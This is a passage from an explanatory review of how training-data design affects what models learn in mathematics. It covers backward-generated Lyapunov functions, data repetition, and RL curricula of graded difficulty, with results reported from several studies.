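The last expression is the rate at which V changes along the point's path. Since V never increases, the point cannot leave the region where V is at most its starting value. For the system x′ = −x, y′ = −y, the function V = x² + y² works, because its rate of change is −2x² − 2y².

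No known method finds a Lyapunov function for every stable system. For polynomial systems, a solver can search for one that is a sum of squares, but this search misses some stable systems. The team's solver took an average of 935 seconds on random polynomial systems with two to five equations. Most random systems are also unstable, so they have no Lyapunov function. Solving random systems is therefore a slow way to make training data, and it can't produce non-polynomial examples.

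Backward generation, which Lample and Charton used for integrals, avoids the search by starting from V:

1. Draw a random V with its minimum at the origin.
2. Take −∇V, which points downhill, and multiply its coordinates by random functions that are never negative.
3. Add a random vector field at right angles to ∇V, which does not affect how V changes.
4. Simplify the resulting equations.

For V = x² + y², the downhill direction is (−2x, −2y), and (−xy, x²) is at right angles to the gradient. Their sum is the system

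x′ = −2x − xy, y′ = −2y + x²

Along any path, V changes at the rate −4x² − 4y². Without the third step, the model could find V by integrating −f. The simplification also matters because an unsimplified system may contain recognizable pieces of V.

### What 300 forward examples changed

The researchers generated one million polynomial systems backward. They also used the solver to make two smaller forward sets of systems with two or three equations. One has 100,000 systems with Lyapunov functions, and the other has 300,000 systems with barrier functions, which satisfy weaker conditions because they may be zero away from the origin.

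The backward-trained model found a correct function for all of its own test systems, 73% of the forward Lyapunov systems and 35% of the barrier systems, with 50 candidates per system. The two forward-trained models solved only 10% and 15% of the backward systems. Alfarano and colleagues argue that a model that had only learned to reverse the generator would score close to zero on forward systems.

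They then added a few forward examples to the million backward ones:

| Added examples | Forward Lyapunov test | Barrier test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 35% |
| 30 barrier | 75% | 61% |
| 300 barrier | 83% | 89% |
| 3,000 barrier | 85% | 93% |
| 30,000 barrier | 89% | 95% |
| 100 Lyapunov | 82% | 29% |
| 10,000 Lyapunov | 86% | 38% |

The 300 barrier examples made up 0.03% of the training set. For integrals, Lample and Charton mixed in 20 million forward pairs and did not test whether a few hundred would have been enough.

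Part of the jump from 35% to 89% may come from learning a slightly different task. The backward data never include an answer that is zero anywhere other than the origin, so the model had not been trained to produce one. This would also explain why 10,000 forward Lyapunov examples hardly helped on the barrier test. The rise from 73% to 83% on the Lyapunov test is better evidence of a wider benefit, because the 300 added examples were barrier functions, although the same solver had produced both those examples and the test set.

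*FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain on a related problem. The task is to find first integrals, quantities that stay constant as a system moves, such as energy. A model trained on 340,000 backward pairs solved 28.4% of a set of systems that a specialized program had already solved. Adding 7,000 of that program's solutions to the training data, or 2% of the data, raised the score to 35.4%.

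The model may have had less to learn from the added examples. The team had made the backward pairs by imitating about 2,000 of the program's solutions, so the data already resembled the test. The answers were also hard to write, often containing dozens of operators.

### New Lyapunov functions, and a retest

Alfarano and colleagues looked for unknown Lyapunov functions in random systems, after discarding those that a simple local test showed to be unstable. The table gives the share of the remaining systems for which each method found a function.

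| Random systems | Sum-of-squares solver | Trained on barrier data | Backward data plus 300 barrier examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 1.1% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 0.7% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | – | – | 12.7% |

Many of the unsolved systems may be unstable, so nobody knows how close these figures are to the maximum. On the smallest systems, the forward-trained model did as well as the mixed one. The backward data seem to have mattered mainly for larger systems, which the forward sets did not include, and for non-polynomial ones, which the solver can't handle.

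Fine-tuning on another small added set, 1,000 of the verified discoveries, raised the success rate on new random systems from 11.7% to 13.5% for systems of two or three equations, and from 9.6% to 11.9% for systems of up to five. Using 5,000 brought no further gain and lowered accuracy on the forward Lyapunov test from 84% to 72%.

A later comparison was less favorable to the transformer. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, gave every method 300 seconds per system and checked all answers in the same way. The transformer succeeded on 81 of 400 generated polynomial systems, while SOSTOOLS, the standard sum-of-squares package, succeeded on 174. On 109 systems from the control literature, the transformer succeeded on 41 and SOSTOOLS on 68. However, Fu and colleagues accepted functions that work on a bounded region, while Alfarano's model was trained to find functions that work everywhere.

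The retest also showed that the transformer, like the integration models, often found the right form but the wrong numbers. When Fu and colleagues kept only the terms of its answers and let an optimizer choose the coefficients, its successes rose from 141 to 263 out of 600 systems, including non-polynomial ones.

Fu's own method uses a language model to propose terms, and its training also included a small added set. The team used local search to find workable terms for systems on which the model had failed. They added 820 such examples, each repeated ten times, to 30,000 others. Successes rose from 297 to 326, but 21 of the 326 came from running the same search at test time, so the added examples may account for only about eight of the 29 extra successes.

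### Fewer examples, seen more often

Charton and Kempe tested repetition by fixing the length of training and varying the number of distinct examples. They trained models to compute GCDs of uniformly sampled operands written in base 1000. The table shows average scores on the stratified test after about one billion training examples.

| Distinct pairs | Passes over the data | Correct GCDs |
|---|---|---|
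| 1 million | about 1,000 | 21 |
| 5 million | about 200 | 38 |
| 25 million | 42 | 62 |
| 50 million | 21 | 60 |
| 100 million | about 10 | 37 |
| New pairs throughout | 1 | 27 |

The best number of distinct pairs depended on the length of training. After 30 million examples, models trained on one or five million pairs had 20 correct GCDs, compared with 13 for the others. Models trained on ten million pairs did best at 150 and 300 million examples, and those trained on 25 million did best from 450 million onward.

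Models trained on the smaller sets fell behind because they overfit, which Charton and Kempe define as test loss rising while training loss still falls. Overfitting began after roughly 30 million examples for models trained on one million pairs and 150 million for those trained on five million, or about 30 passes through the data in both cases. But models trained on 25 million pairs were still the best after 42 passes, so 30 passes is not a general limit.

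Repeating examples determined whether models learned multiplication modulo 67 at all. The operands went up to one million, and each model trained on 600 million examples.

| Distinct pairs | Average accuracy | Models above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| New pairs throughout | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

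The models in the last row always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time because a product is divisible by 67 whenever one of its factors is. Longer training did not help, and none of these models had learned the task after two billion examples. With 100 million distinct pairs, 5 of 19 models had learned it after the same number of examples.

The evidence from eigenvalues is weaker. Charton had needed eight layers for 10×10 matrices, but 4 of 30 four-layer models trained on repeated data reached 99% accuracy. Three had trained on 50 million matrices and one on 10 million. None of the five models trained on new matrices throughout reached 99%. But if their true success rate were also 4 in 30, all five would fail about half the time.

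Charton and Kempe's experiments with repeated examples do not move the training distribution toward the test distribution. The smaller data sets are random samples from the same generator, and they describe training and test data as equivalent in distribution. Their results therefore show that repetition helps a model learn a task, but do not show whether it helps with larger operands or matrices with a different spectrum. The GCD score comes closest to an out-of-distribution result, because the stratified test gives rare GCDs much more weight than they have in training. Repetition improved that score without making rare GCDs more common in the training data.

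### Repeating a random subset

A large data set prevents overfitting and a small one speeds up learning, so Charton and Kempe combined the two. In two-set training, the program draws each example from a small repeated subset, chosen at random, with probability p, and otherwise from the rest of the data.

The best GCD result came from drawing a quarter of the training examples from a fixed subset of 50,000 pairs, out of 100 million. Over 600 million training examples, the model saw each pair in the subset about 3,000 times and every other pair 4.5 times. It got 69 GCDs right on average, compared with 27 when it saw all pairs equally often. When pairs outside the subset were never repeated, the average was 67.

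Modular multiplication needed a larger repeated subset, with fewer repetitions of each pair. Among models trained about 60 times on each of 2.5 million pairs, with new pairs mixed in, 58% reached 99% accuracy, compared with none of those trained without the repeated subset.

Charton and Kempe tested whether a carefully chosen subset works better than a random one. They tried nine kinds, four of which are in this table, and counted correct GCDs. The column headings give the subset size and p.

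| Repeated subset | 50,000; 0.25 | 150,000; 0.25 | 150,000; 0.5 | 500,000; 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 59.4 |
| Operands up to 1,000 | 61.2 | 67.5 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Log-uniform operands | 55.9 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 62.0 |
| Log-uniform operands and GCDs | 62.2 | 71.7 | 66.5 | 72.6 |
| Uniform GCDs | 55.9 | 54.5 | 41.9 | 54.9 |

They conclude that choosing the subset has at best a marginal effect. The best scores support this, since 72.6 is only slightly above 69.4. But the choice can matter. In two of the four settings, a subset with log-uniform operands and GCDs led to 10 and 13 more correct GCDs than the random subset. When Charton used that distribution for all the training data, his best base-1000 model got 91 GCDs right. A good distribution may need many different examples to have its full effect.

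Replacing the repeated examples after 10 to 100 uses made no difference, but models failed to learn when the repeated examples and the others were in separate batches.

### Why would repetition help?

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, attribute much of the benefit of repeating a smaller sample to how fast different layers grow. In one of their tasks, a parity, the answer is the product of six of 20 numbers, each +1 or −1. A two-layer network learned it in 1,500 steps from a fixed sample of 16,384 inputs, but needed more than 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step used every input in the training set, so the smaller sample also reduced total computation about a hundredfold.

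They prove how this can happen for a simpler task, the parity of two inputs out of d. The first layer has to find the two relevant inputs, but its gradient is proportional to the output layer's weights, which start out very small, so it learns slowly at first. Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient that makes the output weights grow is about 1/d. In a random sample of N inputs, with N below d², chance imbalances raise that gradient to about 1/√N, so the output weights grow sooner and the first layer learns faster.

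A small sample may speed up learning without teaching the rule. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a small sample with random labels before switching to the full data, and this sped up learning about as much as correct labels did. Starting with random labels also helped a transformer learn modular addition. Adjusting each layer's initial weight size or learning rate reduced the advantage of small samples and sometimes removed it.

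A small sample is also slightly skewed by chance, so repeating it might help by changing the training distribution, as the added zeros do in modular addition. In tests of this explanation, removing the skew from the sample's inputs left the advantage of repetition intact, and drawing new inputs with the same skew gave a much smaller speedup.

Charton and Kempe found that two-set training failed unless each batch mixed examples from both sets, and this finding still lacks an explanation. Liu's networks, by contrast, trained on the small sample first and the full data later.

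Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer another mechanism. Their task hides one relevant token among T tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and the model must learn both where to look and what to do with the token. At first it spreads its attention evenly and makes little progress. In a simplified model, the length of this plateau is proportional to

T · √d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

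where p is the probability that the relevant token is one particular repeated vector. With d = 64, raising p from 0 to 0.25 cuts the plateau by about half. The model quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector, which shows it where to look, and that helps it learn the rest. The plateau is shorter even on test data without the repeated vector. But the advantage is temporary, because later learning is slower, and more realistic models also begin to overfit.

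Repetition does not help everywhere. Liu and colleagues expect no such speedup in linear regression or most ordinary text. For language models trained on web text, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a widely cited limit of about four passes, after which repeating data has diminishing returns. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) uses a theory of linear regression and tests on language models to show that how many passes are worth as much as new data depends on the data set's size and distribution.

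Fine-tuning on long worked solutions gave a result closer to Charton and Kempe's. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model for 128 passes over 400 solutions. It scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions than the same model trained for one pass over 51,200 solutions.

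The gains stopped once the model had memorized its training data. Part of the benefit came from the model learning to finish its answers. Models trained for one pass completed 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the underlying cause as an open problem.

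## Do the small-model findings hold for language models trained to reason?

Unlike the small models, language models trained to reason are pretrained on huge, mixed datasets. They also work through a problem in writing before they answer, so they can take more steps on a longer problem. Much of their later training is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct final answers without showing the model how to reach them.

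The strongest of these systems now prove theorems that had been open for generations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. A small transformer's failure to integrate a cosine therefore does not show a limit of AI in general.

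Researchers cannot tell from the proof which training data made it possible. To find out, they have to change the data while holding everything else fixed, and so far they have done this with much smaller models, of up to eight billion parameters.

### What a correct answer can teach

In GRPO, a common RL method, the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the solutions fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that problem.

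If a model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts will include both right and wrong answers in 99% of cases. This falls to 8% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 1% at a success rate of 0.1%. Supervised training provides the answer to even a very hard problem, but in RL the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, however common that problem is in the training data.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a strong version of this for a simple task. The input lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, followed by a starting point. The model writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can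 solve this task in a single step at every chain length, so the model has to write intermediate points.

Before RL, the model sometimes follows a link forward, but it also jumps to unrelated points, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Suppose that each step goes forward with probability p and otherwise jumps. Starting k steps from the end, the model then succeeds with probability

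½ + ½ · pᵏ

If p is one half, a small increase in p improves the success rate about 26,000 times as much at k = 1 as at k = 20. From far away, the reward is close to a coin toss whether or not the model tends to go forward. This formula leaves out backward steps, but the full proof includes them.

The positive theorem assumes that a fixed share c of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end. A one-layer linear transformer then learns to go forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every step, from any starting point, in a training time that grows no faster than n²/(c·ε²). The negative theorem assumes that every training problem starts at least a certain fraction of the chain's length from the end. The model's behavior then stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

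Both theorems assume that the model already has a slight preference for going forward. The positive theorem also excludes problems of intermediate difficulty, though including them did no harm in experiments. With chains of 12 points, a model trained only on problems at most four steps from the end solved every test problem, including those 11 steps away.

### From ten operations to twenty

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on more realistic problems, using a setup from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). The setup starts by pretraining a 100-million-parameter language model on 10 billion tokens, consisting entirely of generated word problems with worked solutions. Each problem needs two to ten arithmetic operations.

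Ran-Milo and colleagues then ran 200 steps of RL, changing only the difficulty of the problems, and tested each model on 197 problems with 20 operations.

| Operations in the RL problems | Solved at 20 operations |
|---|---|
| Only 20 | 43.15% |
| 10 to 20 | 84.77% |
| 10 to 17 | 78.68% |
| 10, 13, 17 and 20 | 80.20% |
| 17, 18, 19 and 20 | 48.22% |

A problem counted as solved if any of 128 sampled solutions had the right final answer. The scores therefore measure what the model can solve given many attempts, and they may include some lucky guesses.

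Training on exactly the test difficulty was the worst choice, as with the sums full of zeros in modular addition. Even the model trained on problems with at most 17 operations did far better. The last two rows show whether the mixtures helped only because they were more varied. Both training sets have four levels of difficulty, with a quarter of the problems at 20 operations, but only the set with easier problems worked well.

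The same pattern appeared in ordinary language models with three billion parameters. They had to solve shuffled systems of equations modulo 2, where finding the requested variable's value takes a chain of dependent steps, 14 in the test problems.

| Steps in the RL problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only 14 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

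The models trained only on the hardest problems did about as well as guessing between 0 and 1, the only possible answers. This resembles the coin toss in the theorem, because RL rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct derivation. The mixtures also include short problems, on which careful calculation is rewarded more often than guessing.

### Easy, or just within reach?

The theorem allows all the training problems to be easy, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found that training only on very easy problems did not prepare a model for hard ones. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest why. They ran RL on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

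On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised the success rate on the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11–14 operations raised that share on harder problems, by up to 42 percentage points. Before RL, the model could sometimes solve problems with 11–14 operations, but almost never those with 15 or more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL expands the range of problems a model can solve only when it trains on problems at the edge of the model's ability. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and choosing again as it improves.

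The two studies are compatible. Ran-Milo's successful mixtures for the small language model all contain problems with 10 to 13 operations, at or just beyond the edge of its pretraining, and the unsuccessful sets contain none with fewer than 17. The scores at 20 operations are therefore not enough to tell whether a mixture needs easy problems or only problems that this model can sometimes solve. The 8% and 99% figures for mixed outcomes favor the second explanation, since a stronger model can learn more from the same problem.

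Pretraining also limits what RL can add. Zhang and colleagues wrote problems with the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, one setting appeared in problems with up to 20 operations, while the other appeared, if at all, only in problems with two. Half of the RL problems then used the second setting. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model's skills did not transfer to it during RL. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, so RL could build long solutions from short ones if pretraining had included enough simple examples.

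Another option is to use some of the computation to train the model on worked solutions at the edge of its ability before RL begins. With the same total computation, this beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using 20% of the computation for RL gave the highest first-attempt accuracy on problems with 11–14 operations, while a larger share worked better on problems with more than 14.

### Balancing the patterns in Countdown

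An RL training set can be skewed in ways other than difficulty. In Countdown, the task is to write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. For example, 8, 8, 3 and 3 can make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* groups these expressions into patterns that ignore the particular numbers and treat A + B and B + A as the same. There are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four.

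The usual generator draws a random expression and keeps it if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. It can produce a sum of four numbers in 120 ways (24 orders of the numbers times five arrangements of parentheses), but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. The filter skews the data further, because adding or subtracting random numbers gives an acceptable result about half the time, while multiplying or dividing does so about 5% of the time. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from an existing data set, 18 of the 114 patterns solved none of the puzzles.

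The researchers instead chose a pattern first and then drew numbers for it, aiming for 4,000 puzzles per pattern. Fifteen patterns yielded fewer. For example, A × B × C × D has only 188 puzzles because few products of four numbers stay below 100.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on each data set with the same settings. The model trained on the existing set did much worse on a balanced test and failed to learn most four-number patterns reliably. Part of this gap may come from the test, which had ten puzzles per pattern and so resembled the new training data. But the existing set also gave the model almost no training on some patterns, just as uniform sampling gave almost none on small integers.

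Balancing also cut the share of easy three-number puzzles from almost half of the data to about 15%. A shift toward harder problems ruined the odd-base Collatz models. Qwen2.5-3B may have avoided this because it could already reach some correct answers, though mostly by guessing. Before RL, it solved 66% of three-number puzzles and 20% of four-number ones within 32 attempts, so RL had correct answers to reinforce from the start.

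The balanced data also carried over to larger puzzles. RL used only three and four numbers.

| Numbers in the puzzle | Average accuracy before RL | Average accuracy after RL | Solved within 32 attempts after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 1% | 81% | 94% |
| 5 | 0% | 39% | 68% |
| 6 | 0% | 18% | 45% |

The researchers tested new combinations without new lengths by removing A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, starting with A ÷ B + C. Before RL, it could write them but very rarely used them on puzzles they would solve, even with 512 times the usual number of attempts.

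Some patterns were harder than others even when all appeared equally often. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a four-number expression with division as its last operation, it was right 88% of the time if each side of the division had two numbers, 77% if the three-number part came first, and 61% if that part came last, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). The researchers attribute this to the need to plan ahead, since the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out what to divide by. A generator that gives every pattern the same share may therefore provide too few examples of the hardest ones.

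### Training on parts or on whole tasks

Countdown puzzles always combine several operations. It would be easier to teach each operation separately and hope that the model can combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using exact operations on lists, search trees and other data structures. In a single-operation problem, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from zero, to get 1, 2, 4, 3. In a composed problem, it might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, to get 2, 5, 4, 3.

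Qwen3-4B was trained with RL on either single operations or composed tasks, at lengths of 5 to 10, and tested at lengths of up to 30. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but hardly helped with composed tasks, while training on composed tasks improved both. The difference also appeared in Olmo and Llama models.

Composed problems contain more operations, so models trained on them got more practice in the same number of training steps. Extra practice can't explain the clearest case, a task that required splitting a list repeatedly, processing the parts and merging the results, because every model, including the one without RL, performed the individual operations nearly perfectly. On the full task, the performance of the model trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The model trained on composed tasks did substantially better,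 though its performance also declined sharply.

Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. If each step is right 98% of the time, a solution with 30 steps is right only 55% of the time. He and colleagues add a term for how well the single-operation data cover the situations that arise within a longer solution:

chance of failure ≤ C · (error rate on single operations)

C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of a situation's expected number of appearances in a correct solution to its share of the single-operation data.

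Suppose a ten-step task includes a common situation five times and an unusual one five times, and the unusual one makes up 1% of the single-operation data. C is then 5/0.01, or 500. A model can score 99.8% on single operations and still get the unusual situation wrong 20% of the time, in which case it would fail 67% of the ten-step tasks. As in the integration tests, a high average can hide a weakness on a rare kind of problem, and that weakness causes more failures when a longer task includes that kind repeatedly.

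The chain task from Ran-Milo's theorem doesn't have this problem. The correct next step depends only on the current point, so short problems cover everything a long one requires. In He's tasks, each operation changes the list or tree that the next one works on.

Composed training also helped when the researchers changed the structure of the problems, making search trees more lopsided or more balanced than in training, and graphs denser or sparser. The trained model beat the original in every case, but by less on lopsided trees and sparse graphs. Gains were modest when a task needed a new operation, such as splitting points along two dimensions instead of one, or when a tree problem was worded as a story about booking appointments. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks helped much more.

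The training method also mattered. After supervised training on step-by-step solutions made from templates, the model did well at the training lengths but deteriorated sharply on longer problems, whereas with RL it deteriorated less.

### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

The OMEGA benchmark covers a wider range of mathematics. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 1,000 generated problems for each test and measured three kinds of transfer.

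The model did best on harder versions of familiar problems, but results varied greatly between tasks. Training used complexity levels 1 and 2. On logic puzzles, where the model began at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the training levels and 53 at level 3. On geometry problems, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at level 3 rose only from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when training included levels 1 to 4, so training on easier problems does not guarantee progress on the hardest ones.

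Combining skills was harder. After separate training on two skills, the model often exceeded 69% on each but improved little on problems that needed both. For example, RL on integer divisors and polynomial roots did not improve the model's ability to find common divisors of polynomials. This agrees with He's result. It differs from the success with new Countdown patterns, probably because all the Countdown training puzzles already required the model to combine operations. In OMEGA's best cases, performance on combined problems improved by 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain.

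For the third kind of transfer, the researchers designed test problems that defeat the method learned in training. One training task is to solve cubic equations by trying out fractions as roots. The test includes

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

which has no such root. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in t⁵. After RL, accuracy on problems of this kind was close to zero in most settings. The one clear improvement, of 10 points, came from variants that the old method could still solve.

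RL even did harm in one case, finding the rank of a matrix (the number of its linearly independent rows). Training on ordinary rank problems raised accuracy on them by 56 percentage points but lowered it on unconventional ones from 70% to 40%. Training on narrow data can apparently replace a method that works with one that earns rewards only on the training problems.

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training. All four models' scores started near the maximum and fell to about zero as complexity increased. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems that now prove open theorems. On rank problems, DeepSeek-R1 failed in some cases because it calculated less and guessed more. It devoted about 65% of its written reasoning to calculation at the lowest level but less than 40% at level 7.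 The calculations it did carry out were mostly correct.

### Where unknown pretraining data weaken the conclusions

Generating new test problems keeps the exact problems out of the training text, but that text may still contain similar problems or explanations of the method. OMEGA's "unfamiliar" problems are unfamiliar only relative to the RL data. Qwen2.5 scored 70% on the unconventional rank problems before any RL, which suggests that it had already learned a suitable method. A model may therefore pass such a test by recall, or fail it because pretraining lacked something that RL depends on.

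In Zhang's experiment with two settings, RL failed when simple examples made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and worked when they made up 1%, so the success of RL could depend heavily on this share. Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can measure such shares, and even with access to the data, it would be hard to decide which web pages count as examples of a skill.

Comparisons between RL data sets are safer because both runs start from the same pretrained model. Any equations modulo 2 in Qwen2.5-3B's pretraining data were common to the 52.9% and 96.2% runs, so the RL data must account for the difference. The same reasoning applies to the Countdown and single-operation comparisons. These comparisons do not establish that the better data set would also work better with another model, since a stronger model might solve enough of the 14-step problems to learn from them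 directly.

Checking the model before RL helps, and the Countdown researchers did this for the patterns they had removed. But a model that fails in 32 or even thousands of attempts may still have learned parts of the method. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by generating all the pretraining data themselves. This limits them to a model with 100 million parameters, trained only on generated word problems.
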